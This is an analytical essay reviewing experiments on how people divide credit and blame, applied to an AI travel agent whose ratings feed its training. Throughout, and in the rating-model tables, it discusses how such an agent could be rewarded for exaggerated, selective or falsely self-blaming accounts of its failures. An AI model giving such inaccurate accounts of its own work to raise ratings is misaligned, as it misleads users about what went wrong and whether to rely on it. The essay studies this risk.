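If Pat were just annoyed at having to do the work, satisfaction should have been lower even when the result was merely as expected. In that case, doing the work made no significant difference for four of the six purchases, the exceptions being the poster frame and the hotel room. The small sample is a more serious concern. The 124 students were spread over six versions of each purchase, so only about 20 read any one version. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or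 more, so Pat may have accepted a little of the blame without the researchers being able to detect it.

In the second study, the firm let Pat choose whether to take part. Taking part again lowered expected satisfaction after good results for five of the six purchases. This time it also raised expected satisfaction after bad results, except for the poster frame and the weight-loss plan. Customers who had chosen to do the work seemed to accept part of the blame as well.

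Choosing to take part also reduced the effect of a bad result in some purchases. In the hotel purchase, a disappointing view lowered satisfaction with the firm by a standardised 0.63 when Pat had left the phone call to the travel agent, but by only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, when Pat had chosen to make it. For the bookshelf, the drop was 0.57 when Pat had not taken part and 0.34 when Pat had chosen to. For the weight-loss plan, there was practically no difference. Pat's satisfaction with the process, however, mattered more in all six purchases when Pat had chosen to take part.

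The evidence that choice weakens the bias is indirect, because both groups in the second study had a choice and the claim depends on comparing that study with another. The students were also predicting what Pat would feel. Bendapudi and Leone argue that this made the bias harder to detect, because people show less self-serving bias on someone else's behalf. They cite Jones and Nisbett for this point, which fits the part of the asymmetry that Malle's review did not reject.

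Jin's dissertation, *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users*, provides the missing measure. In an internet survey, Jin asked students to explain the outcomes of scenarios involving machines such as cash dispensers and automated hotel checkouts. The causes they gave were more internal, lasting and controllable when the service had gone well than when it had gone badly. As in the earlier pattern, after a good result, students who had used the machine were less satisfied with the company than those served by an employee, but after a bad result there was no difference.

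### When the partner is a machine

In Jin's scenarios, the machine belonged to a company, which the user could blame. Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass asked in 1998 whether people would use the computer itself as a scapegoat. They gave the computer a communication style that either resembled the user's personality or didn't. People whose computer resembled them were less inclined to credit themselves for success and blame the computer for failure. Moon reported a similar effect in 2003 among people who had told the computer personal things about themselves. They were more willing to credit it when a purchase turned out well and to accept responsibility when one turned out badly.

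Both results resemble the one with friends and strangers. They imply that users may start with more goodwill toward an agent with a long memory and a familiar tone than toward a booking form. But both date from a time when few people had talked with a computer, and newer experiments have produced more mixed results.

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told a random half of the students that they had come first of 74 players and the rest that they had come 68th. The expected bias did not clearly appear. Students told they had come first claimed somewhat more control over the game, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The two groups' views of the app's part did not differ significantly.

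Students' answers depended on how sociable they were. Less sociable students claimed more control when they had won than when they had lost, as the theory predicts. But they also thought the app had acted less deliberately when they had lost, which is the opposite of scapegoating it. More sociable students gave fairly similar answers whether they had won or lost. These patterns are tentative because the study had so few players and asked them only one question about the app and one about themselves. The questions also didn't measure blame directly, since a student could agree that "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and still think it had acted very well.

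In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine buying the wrong phone on bad advice. Those who imagined taking advice from a website's algorithm rated their own responsibility at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.4 for those who imagined taking it from a shop clerk. In a second scenario, set a year later, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had discarded the answers of 47 of the 85 people they recruited, mostly for inconsistency. They also did not ask how much people blamed the algorithm. People may have blamed themselves less because they held the algorithm partly responsible, but they could equally have put the mistake down to bad luck.

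A larger set of experiments points the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described two colleagues processing bank loans who had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't say which of them had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants held the human more responsible when the other colleague was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when participants imagined being the human. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 when paired with an AI and 41 when paired with another person.

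The researchers attribute this to autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned the decision. Self-serving bias apparently remained, with people easier on themselves than observers were by roughly the same amount whether the colleague was an AI or another person. In the fourth study, some participants imagined being the human and others judged the human from outside. When the colleague was an AI, those imagining themselves in the role gave an average of 56 and the observers gave 64. When the colleague was another person, the averages were 45 and 55.

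The disagreement with Beretta and colleagues may come from differences between the situations. Someone who follows an algorithm's advice about phones can say that it was supposed to know better, but someone who approves loans with an AI is expected to catch its mistakes as part of the job. The mother who missed her flight falls between the two, since she relied on the agent to know about connections but gave it the instruction it followed. Nyilasy and colleagues studied only failures, so their results don't show who would get the credit for a good loan.

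Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some versions and inactive in others, and the story ended in either a crash or a narrow escape. Participants then rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, on a scale from −100 to 100.

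People rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when he didn't, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. After a crash, they held the assistant much less responsible than the driver, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, they held the two about equally responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants gave the assistant credit even though they firmly described it as a tool.

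Longin and colleagues compare this with a tendency to hold human advisers more responsible for good results than for bad ones. But a low score after a crash could simply be a sensible judgment about the story, because a warning can prevent a crash but doesn't normally cause one. The researchers also ran the crash stories and the escape stories in separate stages with different people, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. Above all, the participants were observers with no pride of their own to protect. A driver who had just avoided an accident might be less willing to share the credit.

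### When the result comes late

Most of these experiments present one decision and its result together, but an agent may make dozens of choices over a week before anything visibly goes wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, examined what people correct when feedback is delayed. They analysed how 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player decided how many of five aircraft to send to each side. Each person played six games and saw the final score only at the end of each one.

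Both advisers gave imperfect advice, but the defence adviser's mattered more, because the timing of attacks had a smaller effect on scores. The defence adviser recommended launching several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, whereas players scored best when they launched them later, a few at a time. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and began attacking later instead. They made that switch much less often after a good game, so in effect they had noticed a fault but corrected the wrong part of their play.

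Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, but they inferred it from players' behaviour. Players may have attacked later to hold aircraft in reserve, without blaming the attack adviser. After every game, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers to check their interpretation. They also judged mistakes against the strategy that had scored best in these games, which may not be the best possible.

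If the interpretation is right, delay adds errors unrelated to vanity. Parakh and Feigh also cite research by Brailsford and colleagues in which people tended to divide responsibility for good outcomes between the human and the AI, but to assign bad outcomes to only one of them. A user with separate agents for flights, hotels and payments could then give one agent a low rating for another's mistake. A user reading an explanation from any of these agents would be looking for a single party to blame, with little means of identifying the right one.

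### Where an agent's account starts

The experiments therefore don't show a single default way that all users divide credit and blame. Self-serving bias is well established in people, and customers seem to show it when they rate firms. With machines, some evidence shows users keeping the credit, while other evidence shows observers giving it to the machine. People also sometimes blame themselves more for a failure because their partner was an AI. The tendency an agent has to counter therefore depends on its users.

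The earlier rating model shows how much this matters. Suppose again that the agent's true share is 0.5, it succeeds at 60 percent of its tasks, and its rating is 3 + 2ya. The shares below are invented, and in each row they shift by 0.1 in a direction that some of the evidence suggests.

| What users assume before any message | Agent's share after success | Agent's share after failure | Mean rating | Effect of an accurate account |
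|---|---|---|---|---|
| They earned the success and the agent caused the failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.00 | +0.20 |
| They did more of the work either way | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.16 | +0.04 |
| They should have caught the agent's mistakes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.28 | −0.08 |
| The agent earned the success and is not to blame for the failure | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.40 | −0.20 |

Self-serving bias can reduce an agent's net credit five times as much as egocentric bias of the same size, because egocentric users also take on some of the agent's blame. When the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the two biases reduce its net credit by nearly the same amount, because there is little blame to take on.

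Honesty benefits the agent in the first two rows. In the last two, an honest agent would have to correct users' mistakes that favour it, and its rating would fall. Training on ratings would then discourage accurate accounts from the beginning.

Even where an accurate message raises the agent's rating, an exaggerated one can raise it further. If users start from the first row, a message that raises the agent's share of successes by 0.1 and lowers its share of failures by 0.1 makes both shares accurate and adds 0.2 to the mean rating. Moving each share another 0.1 in the same direction adds another 0.2, even though both shares are then wrong in the agent's favour.

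## Experiments in which someone states who was responsible

In the rating model, a message could move the agent's share of responsibility by 0.1 or 0.2. Those numbers were invented, but psychologists have measured something similar among people. In some experiments, they describe the same accident in different words and ask who was to blame, which is relevant to the agent's share. In others, someone apologises, makes an excuse or denies everything, and listeners say what they think of that person. Their answers are relevant to the model's separate term for the user's mood.

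### A change of verb

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Half read agentive wording, which makes a person the doer, saying that she ignited the napkin, toppled the candle and overturned the table. The others read non-agentive wording, which leaves the doer out, saying that the napkin ignited, the candle toppled and the table overturned. Readers can tell from either version that Mrs. Smith started the fire.

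Students who read the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 among the other students. They thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 in damage, compared with $689 among the others. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had scored Mrs. Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The students made her pay more when the panel blamed her more, from $426 at a score of 1 to $974 at a score of 7. But even with the panel's score, the wording made a difference. Students made her pay an average of $731 after reading the agentive story and $578 after reading the other. The $153 gap is about what one or two extra points from the panel would have added.

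The third experiment comes closest to measuring shares of blame. Its 589 participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume. Nearly all of them had already heard of the incident. They read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore, and then divided 100 percent of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share was 38.8 percent with the agentive wording and 30.5 percent without it, while chance's share rose from 33.9 to 42.9 percent. Jackson's stayed at about 27 percent. The effect was much the same among participants who also watched a video of the incident.

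An agent has the same choice between "I booked a connection that was too short" and "the connection turned out to be too short". If the second version lowered the agent's share of the blame by 0.08, as in the Super Bowl experiment, the rating model predicts a gain of about 0.17 stars after a failure, less than half the gain in the earlier example. The actual gain may be smaller, because Fausey and Boroditsky's readers had no reason to suspect the narrator of protecting anyone.

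*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with American adults and Croatian students. The American results matched the originals. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis from Zagreb, reports that the wording changed Americans' judgments of blame by 0.58 standard deviations and the money they asked for by 0.47. Among the Croatian students, it changed blame by only 0.18 and had no clear effect on the money.

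Posavec then wrote 13 new stories about accidents and tested both wordings of each on 462 Croatian speakers. The wording significantly affected blame in four stories and punishment in none. The weaker results may be due to the language or to local customs. Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident even when they think it was her fault. Much of the evidence in English also comes from a single story. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'He Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found the effect among undergraduates too, but again with a story about a napkin. Posavec describes one exception, an experiment by Birk and Kausel about a manager whose mistake led to unfair bonuses. Readers of the agentive version thought the manager had acted less fairly and were more likely to say they would complain.

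Readers can reasonably treat an agentive verb, such as "ignited" in "she ignited the napkin," as a clue to what the speaker believes, so they aren't necessarily making a mistake when they respond to it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an incident and described it in their own words. Those who thought it was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs tended to assign more financial responsibility.

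The effect of wording is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, where people may choose their words according to who was at fault. In the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913, 77 percent of cases containing the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 57 percent of those containing "it burned". Fausey and Boroditsky point out that witnesses and lawyers may have used agentive phrases like "burned it" because the defendant really was more guilty. The same problem affects *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, in which Zhou, Smith and Lee studied over 22,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the writer was in the wrong. How often writers used the passive voice about themselves varied with the verdict they received, but people who have behaved badly may also write differently.

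The evidence is weaker still when the doer is a machine. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 American students read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose advice put people in hospital. One version said it "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure, while the other described it more like a tool. Students rated the chatbot's responsibility at an average of 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second. In a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, the first version appeared to raise the chatbot's rating among students who had used AI very little. It also appeared to lower the company's rating, but this conflicts with the raw averages, in which the company's rating was slightly higher in the first version (72 against 69). Experience seemed to matter much more than wording,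 as the least experienced quarter of the students rated the chatbot at 60 and the most experienced quarter at 34.

All of these stories are about harm. A speaker could describe a success in the same two ways, as in "doctors saved many lives by using the software" and "the software saved many lives by enabling doctors". But we can't infer from the experiments on blame how much credit the second sentence would shift from the doctors to the software.

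### Why naming one true cause works

The selective message after the missed flight avoids an agentive verb and also names the storm. People tend to single out whatever departs from the norm, as in the case of the gardener and the Queen. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) try to explain why in *Cause and Norm*.

In Knobe and Fraser's main example, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. If either had left a pen, the problem would not have occurred. But when people rated how much they agreed that each one "caused the problem" on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

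Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation has three steps:

1. When something abnormal happens, people imagine what would have happened if things had been normal. They rarely imagine a normal event going abnormally.
2. They check whether the outcome would have been different in the case they imagined.
3. If so, they call the abnormal event a cause.

People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, so they notice that his taking a pen made the difference. They are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving a pen she was allowed to take. "Abnormal" covers both what rarely happens and what breaks a rule, and Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine the two into a single judgment. They argue that this habit is useful because it directs attention to what someone should change next time. If the mother thinks the storm was the abnormal part of her trip, she will see no reason to stop using the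 agent or change anything else.

One objection is that people blame the professor first and then call him the cause to justify it. An experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard makes this less plausible as a complete explanation, because it used colliding balls, which people don't blame. Two balls each had to get past a barrier to reach a third ball. One barrier let balls through 80 percent of the time, the other only 20 percent. When both balls had to arrive to push the third through a gate, people named the one that had been unlikely to get through as the cause. When either ball would have been enough, people named the likely one, so the preference for abnormal causes has limits.

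*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) examines what listeners infer when someone explains an outcome by naming one cause. Suppose Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is weak in one of them, but not which. Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" The flatmate will probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, although Suzy hasn't said so.

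To test this, Kirfel and colleagues showed people either the balls or an office where a motion detector went off after two employees came in, one of them against the boss's instructions. They analysed answers from 154 people after excluding 56 who failed checks. When both causes were needed, 89 percent of participants chose the abnormal one as the better explanation, compared with 32 percent when either was enough. Participants then learned which cause someone called Ben had named and had to guess what he had seen. On a scale where 50 meant unsure and 100 meant that Ben's cause was definitely the abnormal one, the average answer was 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either was enough.

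The family missed its second flight only because there was both a storm and a short connection. If the agent writes "You missed the second flight because of the storm", the mother is likely to conclude that the storm was unusual and the connection was not, even though the agent has told her nothing about the connection that she could check. Her inference is less reliable than the one in the experiment, because participants there knew that exactly one of the two causes was abnormal, whereas an unusual storm can coincide with a risky booking.

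A listener who already knows that the storm was exceptional can work out something else. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether the storm needed a second cause to strand her or was enough by itself. Speakers name the abnormal cause 89 percent of the time in the first case and 32 percent in the second, so by Bayes' rule the chance that there was a second cause rises to

0.89 / (0.89 + 0.32) = 0.74

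In their second experiment, Kirfel and colleagues found that people do draw such conclusions. Someone who blames a freak storm may therefore lead listeners to think that something else also contributed, and that this other cause was ordinary.

These inferences make short explanations useful when the speaker is honest. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), people guessed the rule that decided the outcome of random draws from urns. Those who also heard which draw someone had singled out as the cause guessed more accurately than those who only saw the draws. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, show that people's preference for certain causes follows from a formal account of conversation. Because listeners rely on the speaker's choice of cause, a selective account can also mislead them.

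An agent can also say outright that something was abnormal, by calling the storm "unprecedented" or the mother's fare limit "unusual". If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, either word should make it easier to imagine the trip without that factor, and so make the factor look more like the cause. The mother can't easily tell how rare the storm was, but she has a much better idea of whether people like her ask for the cheapest fare. She may also hear "unusual" as a criticism.

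"Unusual" may be the weaker word for another reason. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments on people's unusual behaviour, and the results contradicted the standard view. It argues that when people call a person a cause, they are judging whether that person is responsible. If so, the mother is unlikely to accept that her fare limit caused the problem just because few other customers set one. She would also have to think she had done something wrong. The argument is about people, so it doesn't count against "unprecedented".

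In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to work out what had happened as well as choose which cause to mention. They showed the usual preferences but also deviated from the theories' predictions in important ways. Explaining a real trip also requires both steps, so the 89 percent from Kirfel and colleagues' simpler task may not apply to it.

### What listeners think of the speaker

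A statement about responsibility also changes what people think of whoever made it. In 2019 Shereen Chaudhry and George Loewenstein proposed responsibility exchange theory, which treats thanking, apologising, bragging and blaming as four ways of passing responsibility between two people. Each makes the speaker look better in one respect and worse in another.

| What the speaker does | Outcome | Who gets the credit or blame | Speaker seems |
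|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the listener | good | listener gets credit | warmer, less competent |
| Brags | good | speaker gets credit | more competent, less warm |
| Apologises | bad | speaker gets blame | warmer, less competent |
| Blames the listener | bad | listener gets blame | more competent, less warm |

Chaudhry and Loewenstein's experiments supported this pattern. Warmth and competence are impressions of the speaker, not judgments about what caused the outcome. A mother could think an apologetic agent was kind but not very good at booking flights, and still believe that the storm was the main cause. The apology's effect on her rating would then depend on the question. It would raise her answer to "How pleasant was the agent?" but might not raise her answer to "How likely are you to use the agent again?" If a single rating covered both warmth and competence, the gain in warmth and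 the loss in competence could cancel out.

The theory also fits the earlier prediction that an agent will blame circumstances before it blames the user. In all four exchanges, one of the two people gives something up, but blaming circumstances such as a storm need not hurt either person's reputation.

Descriptions of a dispute between other people can also change whom readers sympathize with, even if their causal judgments stay the same. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people read reports of alleged wrongdoing, including the allegations of sexual assault against the American judge Brett Kavanaugh. Readers tended to express more support for whichever person the report called the victim. The experiments measured whose side readers took, which could have changed even if their beliefs about what had happened did not.

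### Apologies, excuses and denials

People apologise after mistakes, even though it may make them look less competent, partly because listeners already know about the mistake. The apology then tells them little new about it, and suggests that the speaker will try to do better. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues used videos of a job interview to test when an apology does more good than harm. The applicant, an accountant, was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Some viewers learned that she had allegedly done so because she knew the tax rules poorly, a failure of competence, and others that she had allegedly done so on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

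Viewers trusted the accused woman more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation concerned her competence, but the reverse was true when it concerned her integrity. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to improve can outweigh it. People assume that honest people don't cheat, so an apology that admits to cheating even once is enough to convince them that someone is dishonest.

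In 2006 Kim and colleagues compared an apology in which an applicant accepted all the blame with one in which she put part of it on outside causes. Accepting all the blame restored more trust after a failure of competence, but partly blaming outside causes restored more after a failure of integrity. The advantage that blaming a storm has in the rating model therefore can't hold for every kind of failure.

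The agent's booking could look like either kind of failure. "I misjudged how much time you would need" admits to a lack of skill, and Kim's results suggest that the agent would keep more trust by saying this without mentioning the storm. "I knew about a safer connection and did not tell you" sounds more like concealment. In that case, the results suggest that the agent would keep more trust by denying it or pointing to an outside cause, such as the mother's instruction to find the cheapest fare. An agent rewarded for keeping users' trust would then have more reason to be candid about clumsy mistakes than about withholding information. But Kim and colleagues measured whether viewers trusted a job applicant and would hire her, not how much of the error they attributed to her. People may also judge a machine's integrity differently from a person's, or doubt that a machine can have integrity.

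Agentive verbs seem to have the opposite effect in apologies. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone in which people read an apology in either agentive or non-agentive language. Those who read the agentive version thought the wrongdoer had done less harm, had acted less intentionally, felt more remorse and was taking more responsibility. So "I chose a connection that was too short" could make an agent look worse in a neutral report but better in an apology. Readers of the report learn from the verb who did it, while readers of the apology already know that and can learn from the verb whether the speaker accepts responsibility.

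In an experiment that Bernard Weiner and colleagues published in 1987, the experimenters made one student late for a session while another waited. They had some of the late students give a good excuse, some a bad one and some none, and let others say whatever they liked. Good excuses usually named something the student could not have controlled. Students who heard a good excuse had less negative feelings and thought better of the latecomer than those who heard a bad excuse or none, and a bad excuse was little better than none. The late students who could say whatever they liked mostly did as well as those told to give a good excuse, which suggests that people know what listeners will accept.

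The waiting students could not check what they heard, and they rated their feelings and impressions, not shares of responsibility. A plausible lie would have worked as well as the truth, so the experiment shows how listeners react to an account they find weak, not how they react when they discover it is false.

In Kim's 2004 experiments, some viewers learned after the applicant's response that she was guilty, and others that she was innocent. Those who learned she was guilty trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied guilt. Those who learned she was innocent trusted her more if she had denied it, because apologising meant admitting to something she hadn't done. The better response therefore depends partly on what listeners later find out, and the mother may never see the booking record.

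## Robots and chatbots that say who was at fault

All of those speakers were people, and users may hold machines to different standards. Researchers have had robots, animated characters and chatbots fail at a task and then blame themselves, the user or a technical fault. These experiments more closely test the assumption behind the rating model, that an agent loses goodwill by accusing the user and gains some by accepting blame.

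### A robot that blames its partner

Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) tested how people react to such statements in *I think you are doing a bad job!*. They had 60 students play a game with Pepper, the humanoid robot from Horstmann and Krämer's quiz, while an experimenter behind a room divider controlled what Pepper said. The student and the robot took turns counting the objects in ten pictures, and the students thought they were competing against other human-robot teams. A laptop then told every team that it had come sixth and showed a score for each player. The researchers had decided beforehand which player would get the lower score. Pepper responded with either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". It blamed the lower-scoring player for half of the students and the higher-scoring player for the other half.

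In a second round, each team judged whether pictures contained more black or more white. Pepper disagreed with the student about four of the five pictures, and the researchers counted how often the student gave in. Afterwards, the students filled in a questionnaire about the robot. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure was associated with whom Pepper had blamed and with whether it had blamed the right player. These figures are partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1 and excludes variation due to the experiment's other factors.

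| Measure | Whom Pepper blamed | Whether it blamed the right player |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 0.262 | 0.004 |
| Social trust (is it honest and well-meaning?) | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| Willingness to work with it again | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Adopting its answers in round two | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Trust in its performance | 0.040 | 0.001 |

Students thought Pepper was friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and they were more willing to work with it again. All three differences were statistically significant, at about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations. Almost all the students Pepper blamed reacted indignantly. When it blamed itself, most ignored the remark, though a few felt sorry for it and said "awww".

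Whether Pepper was right had no significant effect on any of the six measures. This may be the most important result for an agent that learns from ratings. The students could see from the scores when Pepper was wrong. If people rate a false account as highly as a true one even when they can check it, training on their ratings won't teach an agent to prefer the true one. The mother can't see the booking record, so she is even less able to spot a false account. Ratings might even favour false self-blame, because students seemed to find Pepper friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, although this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

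But an experiment with 15 people in each condition can't show that accuracy makes no difference. Comparing the 30 students who heard a correct statement with the 30 who heard an incorrect one can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Comparing true with false self-blame leaves 15 students on each side, so a difference must be larger than one standard deviation to be reliably detected. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also suggest that students may have found it funny when a robot blamed the wrong player in a game, but a stranded family would not find misplaced blame funny. Because Pepper never stayed silent, we can't tell whether it gained goodwill by blaming itself or only lost it by blaming the student.

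People also disliked being accused in earlier experiments with robots. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* by Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010), people taught a robot their preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly and consistently against the robot that blamed them. They also preferred the robot that blamed itself to the one that blamed the team. An agent that says "we should have left more time" may therefore lose some goodwill, even though it accepts part of the blame.

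In *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014) gave a robot three personalities that blamed the same three targets, and concluded that blame affects trust. Later researchers describe the effect differently. Van der Hoorn and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people trust a robot more when it admits mistakes. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp write that trust did not differ significantly with whom the robot blamed, and that people may distrust a robot that apologises constantly. An agent that sends a message after every task could cause similar distrust, whereas Pepper blamed someone only once.

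Buchholz and colleagues replaced the robot with Sam, an animated character on a screen. Thirty-six people, mostly students, each played a puzzle similar to Tetris with Sam and always missed the top-ten list they were aiming for. In one version, Sam looked angry, asked "What are you doing?" during the game and at the end told the player that the defeat was their fault. In the other, Sam looked regretful and asked "What am I doing?" At the end it said it was "somehow responsible", apologised, explained that it had caught a virus and promised this would not happen again.

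Players who heard the apology rated Sam's trustworthiness at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.55 among players it had blamed. When asked how much they would like to play with Sam again, the first group averaged 4.00 and the second 2.33. An app might ask a similar question after a task. The 1.67-point difference is about four times the gap between self-blame and blaming the user in the rating model's invented table.

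It isn't clear how much of that difference came from self-blame. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues' review *AI Apology* (2024) lists twelve components of an apology, including the word "sorry", accepting responsibility, giving an explanation and promising to improve. Sam's message contained all four and gave the virus as an excuse. The angry face may also have reduced people's goodwill toward the other version.

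Responsibility exchange theory predicts that a speaker who accepts blame will seem warmer but less competent. Pepper and Sam both seemed warmer, but neither seemed significantly less competent. Some of Pepper's partners said they had assumed it had sensors for counting objects, so its self-criticism may not have affected what they thought it could do. The theory also predicts that a speaker who blames someone else will seem more competent, but Buchholz and colleagues report that the robot that blamed the person in the experiment by Groom and colleagues seemed less competent. Users may therefore give a lower rating to an agent that blames them, even when they are rating only how well it did the job.

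### Whether people accept the machine's account

Most of these experiments measured trust or liking rather than how people divided responsibility, and the researchers weren't collecting ratings to train a model. But Buchholz and colleagues asked players who was responsible for the result: Sam, the player or both equally. Just over half chose both, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

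Sam may have persuaded some of the others, but the evidence is weak. Of the roughly 17 players who named only one party, about 12 named the one Sam had blamed, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. A few of the players Sam blamed also said that its discouraging comments had contributed to the defeat, so an accusation can apparently give the user a new reason to hold the agent responsible.

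In the master's thesis *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, Zhang (2021) tested more kinds of response on more people. American students watched videos in which a small robot called NAO worked as a healthcare assistant and took questions about a prescription. In the failure conditions, it gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant one or none, and the person in the video immediately pointed this out. The robot then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something external, denied responsibility, or made no attempt to repair trust. In a further condition, nothing went wrong. Each student watched three videos, which produced 743 usable observations across all conditions.

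Zhang also asked viewers what had caused the failure, using Weiner's dimensions. Viewers were no more likely to place the cause outside the robot when it denied responsibility than when it said nothing (p = 0.79). Neither kind of apology made the cause seem more temporary or harder to control. The comparison of denial with silence used about 350 observations, which should have been enough to detect an effect as large as that of the agentive verbs in the restaurant story. But the person in the video had already said that the robot was wrong, and a denial may work better when nobody contradicts it.

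These results are a problem for the part of the rating model in which a message changes the agent's share of responsibility. Suppose that the share stays at 0.5 after a failure whatever the agent says, and that only the user's mood changes. With the same invented effects on mood as before, the ratings become:

| Account of the failure | Rating if the message changes the share | Rating if it changes only the mood |
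|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Blames circumstances | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Blames the user | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Blames itself | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Blaming the storm is now rated no higher than silence, and self-blame is rated highest. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to apologise whether or not it had done anything wrong. Its apologies would be less self-serving than excuses, but no more informative for the mother, who needs to know whether to use the agent again.

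The two experiments don't rule out that machines can change people's minds about responsibility. Players watched Sam place every block, and Zhang's viewers saw exactly what the robot got wrong. But the mother has not seen the agent choose between two itineraries, so a message about the storm may well be most of what she knows. However, people who had watched the Super Bowl video were still affected by how someone described it, so what a user already knows only partly explains the different results.

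### Excuses and denials

Blaming a failure on something external did not help Zhang's robot much either. The table shows viewers' average trust in the robot after each response, across the three kinds of failure. The averages come from slightly different statistical models, most of which adjust for how much people trust robots in general.

| Response | Trust in its integrity (1 to 7) | Trust in its competence (1 to 11) |
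|---|---|---|
| Apology with an internal cause | 4.71 | 7.69 |
| Apology with an external cause | 4.53 | 7.60 |
| No attempt to repair trust | 4.64 | 7.56 |
| Denial | 4.25 | 7.27 |

Viewers trusted the robot's integrity significantly less when it denied responsibility than when it apologised and blamed an external cause or made no attempt to repair trust. Whether the robot blamed itself or an external cause when it apologised made no significant difference, and both apologies led to about as much trust in its integrity as no repair attempt. Most differences in trust in the robot's competence were not significant. In one exception, after a wrong but relevant answer, viewers trusted its competence more if it apologised and blamed itself than if it denied responsibility (8.09 against 7.29).

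An excuse with an apology was therefore safer than a denial, but no better for the robot than silence. However, Zhang's "external" causes include the user as well as circumstances such as the weather. One example in the thesis, "Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously", nearly accuses the user. The rating model separates blaming the user from blaming circumstances, but this experiment does not. The sample is also less informative than 743 observations suggests, because the analysis treated each student's three answers as if they came from different people.

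Viewers trusted the robot more if they thought the cause was temporary, but not if they thought it was external. This agrees with Weiner's argument that expectations depend on how stable a cause seems. It suggests that an agent gains more by convincing users that a failure won't recur than that someone else caused it. A promise to improve is easy to make, and a user can check it only by relying on the agent again.

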